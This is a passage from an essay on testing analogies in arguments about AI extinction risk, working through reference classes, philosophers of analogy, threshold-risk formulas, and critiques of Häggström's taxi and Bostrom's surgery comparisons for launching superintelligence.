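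When several classes survive this test, a forecaster should report the spread of their base rates, so that no one can present a single favourable figure as the conclusion to draw from history. Reporting the spread also makes clear which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. This was one of Freitas-Groff's replies to the complaint about tennis. In his collection, someone who is very worried is probably relying on what humans did to other animals.

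The last remedy is to weight the classes and combine them. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to intelligent species, followed by known extinction threats, and invited readers to change the weights in his spreadsheet. The weights are still a matter of judgement. But two people who disagree about whether a class deserves a tenth or half of the weight have a much narrower dispute than Anna and Ben, and they can calculate how much their disagreement changes the result.

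### Do structured comparisons predict better?

Some evidence suggests that this kind of discipline improves forecasts. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked on a new school curriculum in Israel. Members of his team predicted that they would need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague to think of similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40 percent of such teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, which was closer to the eight years the project took.

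Green and Armstrong then tested the idea in experiments published in 2007. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising those that had already ended. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover of a telecommunications company, and a confrontation between neighbouring countries over a dam. Experts chose the outcome they expected from a list of three to six. Some used their unaided judgement. Others first described as many similar conflicts as they could, listed similarities and differences, rated each conflict's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one on the list. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

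Random guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time. Unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, and those using the structured method 46 percent. The structured method did better in seven of the eight conflicts, all except the nurses' dispute. When experts could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, accuracy rose to 60 percent, though that figure is based on only 23 forecasts. Discussing the problem with other people did not help.

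In 22 cases, some experts predicted something that conflicted with the outcomes of the analogies they had listed, and they were right 25 percent of the time. The mechanical rule would have been right in 45 percent of those cases. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of pooling all the analogies, which were right only 39 or 40 percent of the time. So weighting many cases together is not always better than finding one that fits closely.

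Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random. People who can recall several analogies may also be better forecasters for other reasons, although experts with more years in conflict management did no better than the rest. The larger problem is applying the result to AI. Strikes and takeovers have happened many times, and some of the experts had lived through one, but nobody has direct experience of anything very close to the launch of a superintelligence.

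### "AI is different"

Some people would reject all these remedies, arguing that no earlier case is close enough. In *But AI is Different*, the pseudonymous writer AgentMa (2026) argues that this reply can be used to dismiss any comparison. If someone points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, the answer is that slaves had human goals and limited power, and superintelligence will have neither. Any other precedent can be dismissed by imagining a future system powerful enough to break it. AgentMa thinks this helps explain why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1 percent or at 50 percent. No observation of present systems can change their estimates. AgentMa doesn't trust armchair reasoning to settle the matter either, since historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery.

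The best reply came from a reader, Vivek S, who argued that there is a much clearer way for AI to automate all human mental work than there was for electricity, television or the internet. The fact that those technologies didn't do so is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will. Vivek S still accepts that they are a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy.

*The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue with a fictional Plato, makes a similar point. Someone who has watched many people sleep can predict that a new person will sleep about eight hours, but should be less confident about a cat, and less still about an analogy between sleep and death. Plato worries that every software manager will then claim that their project is as unlike other projects as a cat is unlike a human. The other speaker replies that such managers are fools, which is fair but gives readers little help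 in identifying them.

A more useful test is to ask which difference the speaker means, and which cause of the earlier outcome it removes. "AI will not share human goals" passes because it bears on why coerced people behaved as they did, while "AI is unprecedented" fails because it names no specific difference. The vaguer objection also applies to alarming precedents, so someone who says superintelligence is too strange for the history of slavery to be reassuring cannot then cite the fate of the megafauna as a warning.

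### Choices have no base rate

All of this helps with predictive analogies, because people can check the predictions against what happened. Green and Armstrong could mark each forecast right or wrong because they knew how the conflict had ended. Nobody can mark a decision analogy this way, because the outcome alone doesn't establish whether the decision was right. A passenger who refuses to board the plane that might crash chooses well even if it lands safely, and a patient who dies in surgery may still have been right to consent.

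Better base rates could give Anna and Ben a shared estimate of the risk. Suppose they work through every class in Freitas-Groff's collection and settle on 4 percent. Anna will say that nobody should board a plane with a 4 percent chance of crashing, and Ben will say that a dying patient should gladly accept surgery with a 4 percent chance of death. Both are right about the everyday cases, but they are no closer to agreeing about AI.

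Listing more cases would not settle the argument. Suppose both sides collect a hundred everyday choices with a 4 percent risk of death, and agree that refusing is right in seventy and accepting is right in thirty. This would not mean that refusing to build superintelligence has a 70 percent chance of being right, since they could change that number by adding more cases about planes or patients. They would do better to ask what the seventy cases have in common that the thirty lack, and then whether the decision about AI has it too.

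## How to set out a comparison so that it can be tested

To find out why people refuse some risks and accept others, someone has to take each comparison apart. Five steps will do it:

1. State the verdict in the source case, including who should do what.
2. List the features of the source case that produce that verdict.
3. Check whether the target case has each feature.
4. Look for a *critical difference*, which is a difference in a feature on which the verdict in the source case depends.
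5. Say which way each difference pushes, towards the same verdict or away from it.

Courts already reason much like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1932 British case in which the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. It did so because the manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would hurt someone and the customer had no chance to examine the drink. A later court applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about its defects. That knowledge was a critical difference, even though a lift looks far more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer.

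The fifth step is included because a difference can also strengthen an argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which is some reason to think that simple organisms could live on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. That makes ancient Mars less like Antarctica than present-day Mars is, but a better candidate for life, because cold is an obstacle to life in both places.

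### Why counting similarities fails

Counting the properties two cases share is a poor way to test a comparison, because nobody can say how many properties a thing has. A plane and an AI system are both machines, both expensive and both built by engineers, and anyone can make that list longer. The same problem undermines John Stuart Mill's view that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they share any further property is 0.9. As the encyclopedia points out, an advocate will also emphasise the similarities and a critic the differences, so neither list is a fair sample.

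In *Models, Analogies, and Theories* (1964), Achinstein criticised philosophers who thought that one theory is an analogy for another if the two have the same formal structure. In his example of swans and line segments, a rule that rewards every similarity would also count their shared logic as evidence that congruent lines gather in groups, as swans do.

*A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (Davies and Russell, 1987) gives an example in which the amount of similarity stays fixed. Suppose someone examines a single red robin and notices that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak is scratched. It is reasonable to expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak, but not to have a scratched beak. The two birds are equally alike whichever prediction someone makes, so the difference between the predictions must lie in how being a red robin bears on leg length and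 on scratches.

### Two columns

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogies in a table, with one column for the source case and one for the target. For example, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that there might be life on other planets because they resemble the Earth. In a table comparing the Earth with Mars, the rows would record that both orbit the sun, have at least one moon and turn on an axis. Hesse called these similarities horizontal relations. Vertical relations, which she required to be causal, connect features within one column, such as having a moon and supporting life.

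Reid's argument shows why the vertical relations matter more. Easwaran's review of Paul Bartha's 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning* mentions the conjecture that life on Earth began in tide pools. If that is right, a moon matters to life because it raises tides, and the moons of Mars are too small to do so. "Has a moon" is then a possible critical difference between the planets, though it looks like a similarity until someone asks what a moon has to do with life.

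The economist John Maynard Keynes supplied names for the rows. In *The Nature of Argument by Analogy*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), he called the features two things share the *positive analogy* and the features only one has the *negative analogy*. He also distinguished known similarities and differences from those that complete knowledge would reveal. The encyclopedia adds the *neutral analogy*, the features of the source case that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. In the plane comparison, the possibility that everyone dies belongs to the positive analogy for anyone who takes AI risk seriously. The safety of staying behind belongs to the neutral analogy until someone shows what would happen to people without superintelligence.

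Hesse was writing about science, where a vertical relation links a cause with an effect, but in a decision analogy it links a reason with a verdict. For example, the safety of the terminal is part of the reason a passenger should stay there. Hesse did not propose this use of the table, but it requires an arguer to write down the reasons that a comparison usually leaves unstated.

### When does a conclusion carry over?

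Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, restates two conditions for a good analogical argument. *Prior association* requires a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the conclusion. *Potential for generalization* requires that there be no compelling reason to rule out the same connection in the target case.

One of Bartha's examples comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with a fixed perimeter, the square has the largest area. The conjecture is that the cube likewise has the largest volume of all boxes whose edges add up to a fixed length. Bartha starts with the proof for rectangles. If the two sides are *x* and *c* − *x*, the area is *x*(*c* − *x*), and calculus shows that this is greatest when *x* = *c*/2. The proof uses a formula for the perimeter, a formula for the area and a theorem about maximum values. Boxes have a counterpart for each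 of these, which makes the conjecture plausible without anyone having to count the ways in which boxes resemble rectangles.

Bartha's test is fairly easy to pass, since it requires that at least one critical feature be present in the target and that none be known to be absent. Passing shows only that the conclusion is worth investigating. Easwaran explains this with Bartha's example of someone shopping for a used car. If she is still considering a red 2006 Toyota Prius, she should also consider, but not yet buy, a car she knows only to be a red Toyota, because it might turn out to be just as good. As long as nobody knows what would happen without superintelligence, the plane and operation analogies can both pass the test, even though they lead to opposite advice.

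A verdict can carry over with certainty only if people know more. Davies and Russell (Stuart Russell, whose later remarks Bostrom linked with Russian roulette) called the missing knowledge a *determination rule*. In symbols,

*Q* = *F*(*P*₁, ..., *P*ₘ),

which means that the features *P*₁ to *P*ₘ together fix the value of *Q*. A car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year fix its price, for instance. Suppose John's 1982 Ford Mustang is worth $3,500 and Bob's car matches it in all six respects. Then Bob's car is worth $3,500 too. If John's car is red, it doesn't follow that Bob's is, because these six features do not fix the colour.

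The source case is still necessary under a determination rule, unlike under the hidden rules that some logicians find in a priori analogies. The rule identifies which features determine the price but not the price itself, so someone has to find out what John's car is worth. In the same way, people may know which features settle whether a gamble is acceptable without knowing how to weigh them, and their firm judgement about the plane gives them the answer for one combination of those features. Davies and Russell suggest that experts, too, may find it easier to name the factors in a decision than to state a complete theory of it.

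The encyclopedia's objection is that people seldom know all the relevant factors. For example, researchers test drugs on animals partly because they do not know which features of the body will matter. In *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988), Davies proposed a statistical counterpart to determination, but it also requires knowing in advance which factors affect which outcomes. Another problem is that a determination rule transfers a verdict only between cases that match, and no everyday case matches the AI decision in every respect.

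A verdict on one case can apply to another even when the two differ. If a 10 percent chance of a crash is enough to make boarding a plane wrong, then boarding an otherwise identical plane with a 20 percent chance is wrong too. This kind of argument works if every feature that matters is at least as bad in the target as in the source. If even one of those features is less bad in the target, the argument fails, and someone has to weigh the differences against each other.

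### Norton's doubt

John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. In deductive logic, anyone who knows "if A then B" and "A" may always infer "B". Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that analogy has no such rule, and that each attempt to repair the old rules adds conditions but still leaves something to intuition. In the early nineteenth century, scientists inferred that heat is a conserved substance because it flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid flows. The analogy seemed strong but failed when Joule and others found that heat can be converted into work, which no rule about analogies could have revealed.

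Norton suggests looking for a fact that covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and concluded that they were mountain tops. He compared them to mountains on Earth at sunrise, but according to Norton his conclusion depended mainly on the fact that light travels in straight lines and reaches high points first, which is true in both places. Galileo could equally have pointed to the tip of someone's nose as the person turns towards a lantern.

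Bartha agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy. But he replies that investigators often use an analogy before they know of any fact that covers both cases, and that criteria can guide them at that stage. In the geometry example, people can see that the conjecture about boxes is promising without knowing a theorem for every number of dimensions.

Norton's doubt also applies to the five steps. Following them cannot guarantee that an analogy is sound, because the second step requires judging why the verdict in the source case is right, and two people can disagree about that. The steps are most useful in the setting Bartha imagines, where an advocate presents an analogy to a polite but moderately sceptical critic. The advocate has to commit to a list of reasons, and the critic can then challenge any of them or add another.

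### Five tests for a risky choice

For decisions about risk, much of that list follows from the structure of the choice. Suppose an action ends in catastrophe with probability *p* and otherwise succeeds. Let *G* be the value of the outcome if it succeeds, *C* the value if it ends in catastrophe, and *N* the value of the outcome if nobody acts. Someone who goes by average results should act only if

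(1 − *p*)*G* + *pC* > *N*, which is the same as *p* < (*G* − *N*)/(*G* − *C*).

The fraction on the right is the *threshold risk*, the probability of catastrophe above which the action stops being worth taking, on the stated assumptions. Two of the five tests come from terms in this formula, and three come from things it takes for granted:

- *N* is the baseline. What happens if nobody takes the risky action?
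- *C* depends on how final the loss is. Can people recover from it?
- The formula adds up gains and losses as if they all fell on one person. Who actually bears the risk, and did anyone ask them?
- It treats the choice as now or never. Is it possible to wait?
- It contains a single figure for *p*. Does anyone know the odds?

This list is a proposal, and other people might divide the features differently. It also leaves some out. The size of the benefit, for example, affects *G* but has no test of its own. The list also does not cover who controls the action, whether someone who refuses can prevent others from going ahead, or whether people will take the same risk once or many times. When one of these matters to the verdict, it needs a row in the table.

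### Häggström's taxi

The taxi comparison is good to practise on because its author lists some of the differences himself. In it, the driver offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing all four people in the car.

Häggström asks whether a passenger should give permission, and the verdict is no. But his conclusion about AI concerns Sam Altman, who is in the driver's position. The argument therefore also needs the claim, which few people would deny, that a driver should not jump if any sensible passenger would refuse.

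Refusing is right because the gain is trivial, the loss is death, and the family can wait safely until the bridge comes down. Suppose everyone in the car has 40 years left to live, and we measure value in time. Then *N* is 40 years, *G* is 40 years and five minutes, and *C* is zero. The threshold risk is about one in 4.2 million, and the driver is proposing a risk about 42,000 times higher.

The target case is the release of a new AI model. Häggström had GPT-5 in mind, though he extends the argument to the companies' overall direction. The benefit and the risk must come from the same release, so a critic cannot defend GPT-5 by citing diseases that a superintelligence might cure.

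| Feature | Taxi | Release of a new AI model | Which way the difference pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 1 percent | Unknown | Towards restraint, if the risk could well be high |
| Stakes | Four lives against five minutes | Eight billion lives against a much larger benefit | Depends on which side grows more |
| Permission | The driver asks | The company asks almost nobody | Towards restraint |
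| Baseline | Waiting is safe | Disputed | Towards release, if other dangers are serious |
| Chance to wait | The bridge soon comes down | Delay may or may not make release safe | Towards release, if delay would not help |
| Repetition | One jump | Many releases | Towards restraint |
| Control | If the driver refuses, nobody jumps | Another company may go ahead | Weakens the case for one company stopping alone |

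Häggström points out the differences in the top three rows and argues that all three make Altman's duty of restraint even greater than the driver's. He is right about permission, because the driver at least asks the people whose lives he would risk.

An argument for restraint needs more than unknown odds, because the true risk could be lower than 1 percent as well as higher. Häggström says that a risk of 10⁻³⁰ from GPT-5 would hardly be worth worrying about. He argues for restraint because he judges current risk levels to be well into double-digit percentages and thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

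His argument about the stakes is weaker. He points out that AI puts vastly more lives at risk than the four in the taxi, and he acknowledges that five minutes is insignificant compared with the good GPT-5 might do, but he doesn't compare the two increases. Suppose all eight billion people took the taxi's bargain together, each gaining five minutes if it succeeds and all dying if it fails. The gain and the loss would both be two billion times larger, so the threshold risk would still be one in 4.2 million. Larger stakes lower the threshold only if the loss grows by a bigger factor than the benefit.

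In both cases, each person risks the same loss, one life, so the comparison depends on whether the average benefit is more or less than five minutes. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a new model saves each person ten hours in total. The threshold rises to about one in 35,000, so this difference weakens the case for restraint. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But if each person would lose 40 years, that risk shortens each person's expected life by about 21 minutes, far less than ten hours. Häggström is wary of relying on such averages when the probability is tiny. A risk of 1 percent would still be about 350 times too high, so the illustration does not make a dangerous release acceptable.

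Several arguments could still support his claim about the stakes. Human extinction would also prevent all future generations, and a rogue AI might destroy the rest of the biosphere too. The benefits of a product go mainly to its customers, while the risk falls on everyone, and some people would deny that time saved for one group can outweigh the deaths of another. Larger stakes also strengthen the case for checking first, because a safety study that costs the same however many people are in danger is worth far more when it might save eight billion lives than when it might save only four lives.

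The critical difference could be the baseline, meaning how safe people are if they decline the risk. Häggström's verdict depends on the family being perfectly safe at the edge of the canal. He reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 percent risk of extinction from AI, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might help against it. Häggström discusses this view later in his paper but does not add the baseline to his list of differences. If Aaronson is right about the other threats, declining the risk from AI would not guarantee humanity's safety.

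Häggström has a good reply, which is that the taxi jumps only once. A company that accepts a 2 percent risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and so would its competitors. If the risks are independent, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. He thinks the excuse that someone else will build the technology anyway helps explain why companies go ahead but does not justify it, and it is no argument against all of them stopping together.

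Some of the differences strengthen the case for restraint and others weaken it, so Häggström cannot argue that whatever holds for the driver must hold even more strongly for Altman. His conclusion may still be correct. If the risk is in double digits, it exceeds even the 2 percent that Aaronson would accept. But the case for restraint then rests mainly on the size of the risk, and the taxi comparison provides no evidence about that.

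## What happens if nothing is done

Häggström's family can wait by the canal, the airline passenger can go home and the roulette player can put the gun down. None of them gives up much by refusing, whereas the heart patient will probably die within months without the operation.

This difference in baseline accounts for much of the disagreement between the comparisons, as swapping the baselines shows. Suppose a passenger has 40 years left to live and values the trip as much as one extra week of life. By the formula for threshold risk, the passenger should accept a risk of at most about one in 2,100, so a 10 percent chance of a crash is some 200 times too high. Now suppose everyone at the gate has six months to live, and the only hospital that can cure them, giving each of them ten years, is at the flight's destination. The threshold rises to 95 percent, and they should board the same plane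 despite the same warning from the engineers. Changing the baseline can also reverse the advice about the operation. A person with a healthy heart has nothing to gain from bypass surgery and should refuse it however small the risk.

The passengers who stay in the terminal will also die one day, but people call the terminal safe because flying wouldn't prevent their deaths. Doing nothing is therefore unsafe, in the relevant sense, only if it leaves people exposed to a danger that the risky action would remove.

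### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence is unsafe. Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people every day. Civilisation as a whole also faces some continuing risk, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies appear. Superintelligence could reduce all of these dangers, so he sees a choice between two risky paths. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", and adds that most people who have ever lived are already dead.

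He then puts numbers on the choice, using a simple model with two options: launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, he assumes, people now alive have 40 more years on average. That is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, they have 1,400 years. If it fails, which happens with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if

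(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is the same as *x* < 1 − 40/1,400.

The threshold risk, below which launching superintelligence would raise average life expectancy, is about 97 percent. At exactly 97 percent, people would live 42 more years on average, two more than without superintelligence, although everyone would very probably die on the day of the launch.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life too. Let *m*₀ be the share of people who die each year before superintelligence, and *m*₁ the share who die each year after a successful launch. If a death rate *m* never changes, people live another 1/*m* years on average. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Never launching is then worth *q*₀/*m*₀, launching is worth (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁, and launching is better if

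*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The first four thresholds below are Bostrom's. The last two are illustrations, which keep his life expectancies but value the years differently.

| If the launch succeeds | Threshold risk |
|---|---|
| People live 1,400 more years | 97.1% |
| People live 1,400 more years, each twice as good | 98.6% |
| People live 60 more years | 33.3% |
| People live 60 more years, each twice as good | 66.7% |
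| People live 1,400 more years, but value later years less, at a discount rate of 3 percent a year | 44% |
| People live 1,400 more years, but a life 100 times as long is worth only ten times as much | 83% |

The 60-year case could arise if superintelligence improved medicine but for some reason did not stop ageing. Even then, the break-even point would be a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

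The fifth row shows how much of the 97 percent comes from years in the very distant future. Bostrom himself tries a 3 percent discount rate in a later model. In that model, if safety research makes no progress, the best choice is to launch when the risk is 20 percent but never to launch when it is 50 percent. The last row reflects a different doubt, which he also takes seriously. He says few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately.

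Some estimates of the actual risk are in the range where these choices matter. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, said that building AI as fast as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover" (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*). If a takeover killed everyone, a 50 percent risk would be well below the threshold in the first row and above it in the third and fifth. The risk of death could be lower than 50 percent, because a takeover might leave many people alive.

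Bostrom warns against reading 97 percent as an "acceptable" level of risk, although the heading of his own table uses that word. He says the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and that he introduced more complicated models because this one leaves out so much.

### Where the 1,400 years come from

In developed countries, between 0.05 and 0.08 percent of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year. Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone at about that rate permanently. A yearly risk of 0.07 percent gives an average remaining lifespan of 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400 years. He considers this conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents, and superintelligence might prevent many of those too. He told a reader that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk from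 AI is high.

The number holds only if doctors can reverse ageing in people who are already old and everyone gets the treatment. Society would also have to stay as safe for many centuries as a rich country is for a healthy twenty-year-old. In the model, death rates also fall as soon as the launch succeeds. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach people around the world. A superintelligence's cures could face the same delays.

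Still, the threshold does not depend much on the exact figure. It would be 94 percent if success brought 700 years of life, and 71 percent if it brought only 140. To reject the surgery argument by disputing the medical benefits, a critic has to argue that superintelligence would add decades at most.

### Would medicine advance anyway?

The estimate that people have 40 years left without superintelligence assumes that death rates stay as they are. Medicine will probably improve anyway, but ordinary progress makes little difference to the threshold. Doubling people's remaining years to 80 would lower the threshold from 97 to 94 percent, and people would need 700 remaining years for it to fall to 50 percent. Ordinary progress matters much more if superintelligence offers only a modest benefit. In the 60-year case, 20 extra years from ordinary medicine would remove the reason for taking the risk.

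Bostrom considers the possibility that a breakthrough against ageing comes before superintelligence. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, since most people now alive could expect to see it. One reader fairly complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of AI safety research in great detail. Bostrom told another reader that progress on longevity has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

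In the discussion under Bostrom's paper, another critic called the choice a false dichotomy, arguing that people could get very ambitious benefits from technology, including AI, without building systems that act on their own and can do everything. On this view, the heart patient has a drug to try before agreeing to surgery. The question is then whether narrower AI tools could find treatments for ageing or whether that takes a superintelligence. Researchers can make progress on that question by building the tools, without the risk of launching a superintelligence.

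### Now or never

The model compares launching today with never launching, but even Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to want "never". If the real alternative is a later and safer launch, the baseline is much better than 40 years.

Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk to 10 percent. At the constant death rate in Bostrom's model, 2.5 percent a year, about 22 percent of people now alive would die during the wait. The rest would have a 90 percent chance of another 1,400 years. Counting the years lived during the wait, the average person could expect about 990 years. Launching today would be better only if its risk were below 29 percent. Under the same assumptions about medicine, the threshold was 97 percent when the alternative was never launching.

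Even this exaggerates the harm of waiting. A death rate of 2.5 percent would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day. He needs the higher rate because he assumes a constant risk of death and an average of 40 remaining years of life, whereas real people mostly die late in life. This doesn't affect the choice between now and never, which depends only on the averages. But it matters when deciding how long to wait, which is the subject of most of his paper.

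The baseline also depends on who is choosing. For humanity acting together, doing nothing could mean a world without superintelligence. If a single company does nothing, its competitors will carry on, so it has to compare its own launch with theirs. A government that does nothing will get whatever the companies build, so its baseline is a race between them, and a ban is the action that needs justifying.

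### Who is the patient?

So far the patient has stood for each living person. Bostrom's calculations use a *person-affecting view*, under which a choice is good or bad according to its effects on people who already exist, so the absence of future generations is no loss in itself. On this view the diagnosis is correct, since everyone now alive has a fatal condition.

Humanity does not have that condition, because although its members have always died, enough of them had children first that eight billion people are alive now. In an interview quoted by Futurism, the journalist Steven Levy pointed out to Bostrom that after an AI catastrophe "there's no more people being born". Bostrom replied that he had been very concerned with that, but that this paper asks what would be best for people who exist now. An ordinary operation is a poor guide here because the patient's children are still alive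 if it fails.

To show what the calculation leaves out, one reader proposed a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years, the same as in Bostrom's gamble, which has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom confirms in a footnote that his probability of doom can also mean the expected share of people killed. The reader thought almost everyone would find the certain version abhorrent. But anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the gamble is worse, because in the certain version 240 million people survive and can have descendants. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to progress, even when the calculated outcomes are the same. That may explain why the certain version seems repugnant, but it does not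 show that extinction is no worse than a disaster with survivors.

If humanity is the patient, the illness is the other dangers that superintelligence might remove, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Suppose a successful launch would remove every other threat of extinction, and all that matters is whether humanity still exists in 50 years. The threshold risk then equals the chance that something else would wipe humanity out in that time. In Freitas-Groff's collection of past frequencies, the mean for known extinction threats was 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000, and the highest estimate was about one in 1,800. The past may be a poor guide to new weapons. A risk of 0.1 percent a year over a century would add up to 9.5 percent. Scott Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2 percent risk from AI makes sense if he thinks the risk from other dangers is between these figures.

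Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared the one-off risk of launching AGI with the risk that accumulates from other sources. He was surprised how easily launching with a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though any such estimate is very speculative. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks, which worried him.

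Bostrom gives no figure for the other risks. One of his readers guessed that nuclear war and similar disasters have about a 1 percent chance of happening each year, but thought they would set humanity back by centuries rather than end it. Bostrom pointed out that such a collapse would still be devastating for people now alive. Even so, these risks are a small part of his case for launching, because an extra 0.1 percent chance of death each year would only reduce the average person's remaining 40 years to about 38 and a half. Ageing is a far bigger threat to individuals, but the case for launching for the sake of humanity as a whole has to rest on the other risks.

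A person can care about both people alive today and humanity's future. Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out his own concern for future generations. He guesses, without citing a survey, that ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. A defender of Bostrom's approach cites research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people asked in the simplest way did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. The defender grants that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but thinks they care far more about whether their parents will die.

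### What earlier generations would have done

Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, asked readers to apply the same reasoning to earlier generations. He thought that people who followed it would have gambled everything on "extremely tenuous chances of immortality", and that humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago.

Suppose a medieval king had an elixir that would either give everyone alive 1,400 years or kill them all, and that his subjects had 40 years left. With these numbers, which come from the simple model, the elixir would need at least a 2.9 percent chance of working to be worth using. The required chance shrinks as the promised lifespan grows, so for a million years, one chance in 25,000 would be enough. On this view, the king would have no reason to count the loss of everyone born since.

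A defender could say that no earlier generation had a serious prospect of curing ageing and that ours may have one. That is a good reason to think the king would have been wrong about his elixir, but most people would think he should leave it alone even if he was right about the odds. Habryka's objection therefore works against the person-affecting view as a complete guide to such choices, but it does not challenge the arithmetic about living people.

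Bostrom had already told another critic that he would not argue the view was the correct one, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a fuller ethics, and that it helps to work out the implications of one element at a time when ethics is complicated. He also told Habryka that governments act on an even narrower basis, since they care relatively little about people in other countries.

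Habryka accepted that philosophers can usefully explore a view they do not hold, but he complained that the paper often omits the condition that only existing people count. Its conclusion states that surgery is the appropriate analogy and Russian roulette is not, without mentioning that condition. He is right about that sentence. If only existing people count, the surgery comparison reasonably describes what they stand to gain and lose, provided that a successful launch would cure them.

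### A rule for baselines

An analogy fails this test if putting the target's baseline into the everyday story would reverse the verdict.

Bostrom's patient has only months to live and the average person has 40 years, but that difference doesn't matter if the operation offers 1,400 years and the only alternative is never to have it. Both should then accept a 10 percent risk of death. But if the patient is humanity, and its other dangers amount to one chance in 20,000 over the next 50 years, humanity should refuse the same risk, because the condition being treated will almost certainly do no harm in that time.

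## Whether the loss can be recovered

When a patient dies during surgery, the surgeon can find out what went wrong and do better next time. After a plane crash, investigators study the wreckage and airlines change their procedures. The deaths are final, but everyone else can recover and learn from them. If AI killed all of humanity, nobody would be left to recover or learn. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, gives this as the reason existential catastrophe is a fundamentally different problem from the harms AI already causes.

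### From a house fire to extinction

The five everyday comparisons can be sorted by who is left afterwards.

| Who is left | Everyday case | Possible harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| The victims, who can learn from it | A house fire that everyone escapes | A chatbot that insults its users, or a costly software failure |
| Other people, who carry on | The plane, the revolver, the taxi and the operation | Fatal medical advice, or an AI-assisted attack that kills millions |
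| Nobody | None | Human extinction |

None of the everyday cases belongs in the bottom row. This difference is a reason for restraint for anyone who cares what happens after they die. But a passenger who cares only about staying alive has no reason to mind whether a crash kills 200 people or eight billion.

People have risked an unrecoverable loss before. Häggström recounts that some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought this very unlikely, though their report called further work "highly desirable". The people in charge went ahead with the test in July 1945 without knowing what physicists know now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

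Some losses don't fit the table, because people would survive but could never recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment means that people have no realistic way of regaining their influence, though they may live in comfort. Letting AI make important decisions is not permanent disempowerment if people can still take back control of those decisions.

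They also point out that a prediction of extinction is harder to support than a prediction of disaster. People live far apart and in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why rescue, adaptation and rebuilding would all fail.

Survival could also be worse than death. One reader of Bostrom complained that his argument leaves out futures in which many people end up in inescapable servitude. Counting such futures would make the value of catastrophe negative in the formula for threshold risk. If the bad outcome were as bad as 1,400 years of good life would be good, the threshold in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97 to 49 percent.

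### What insurance does

The Future of Life Institute compared AI safety research to fire insurance, but insurance doesn't prevent fires. It uses premiums paid while a house stands to compensate the owner if the house burns down. That requires a surviving homeowner and an insurer that still has the money to pay, and neither would exist after human extinction.

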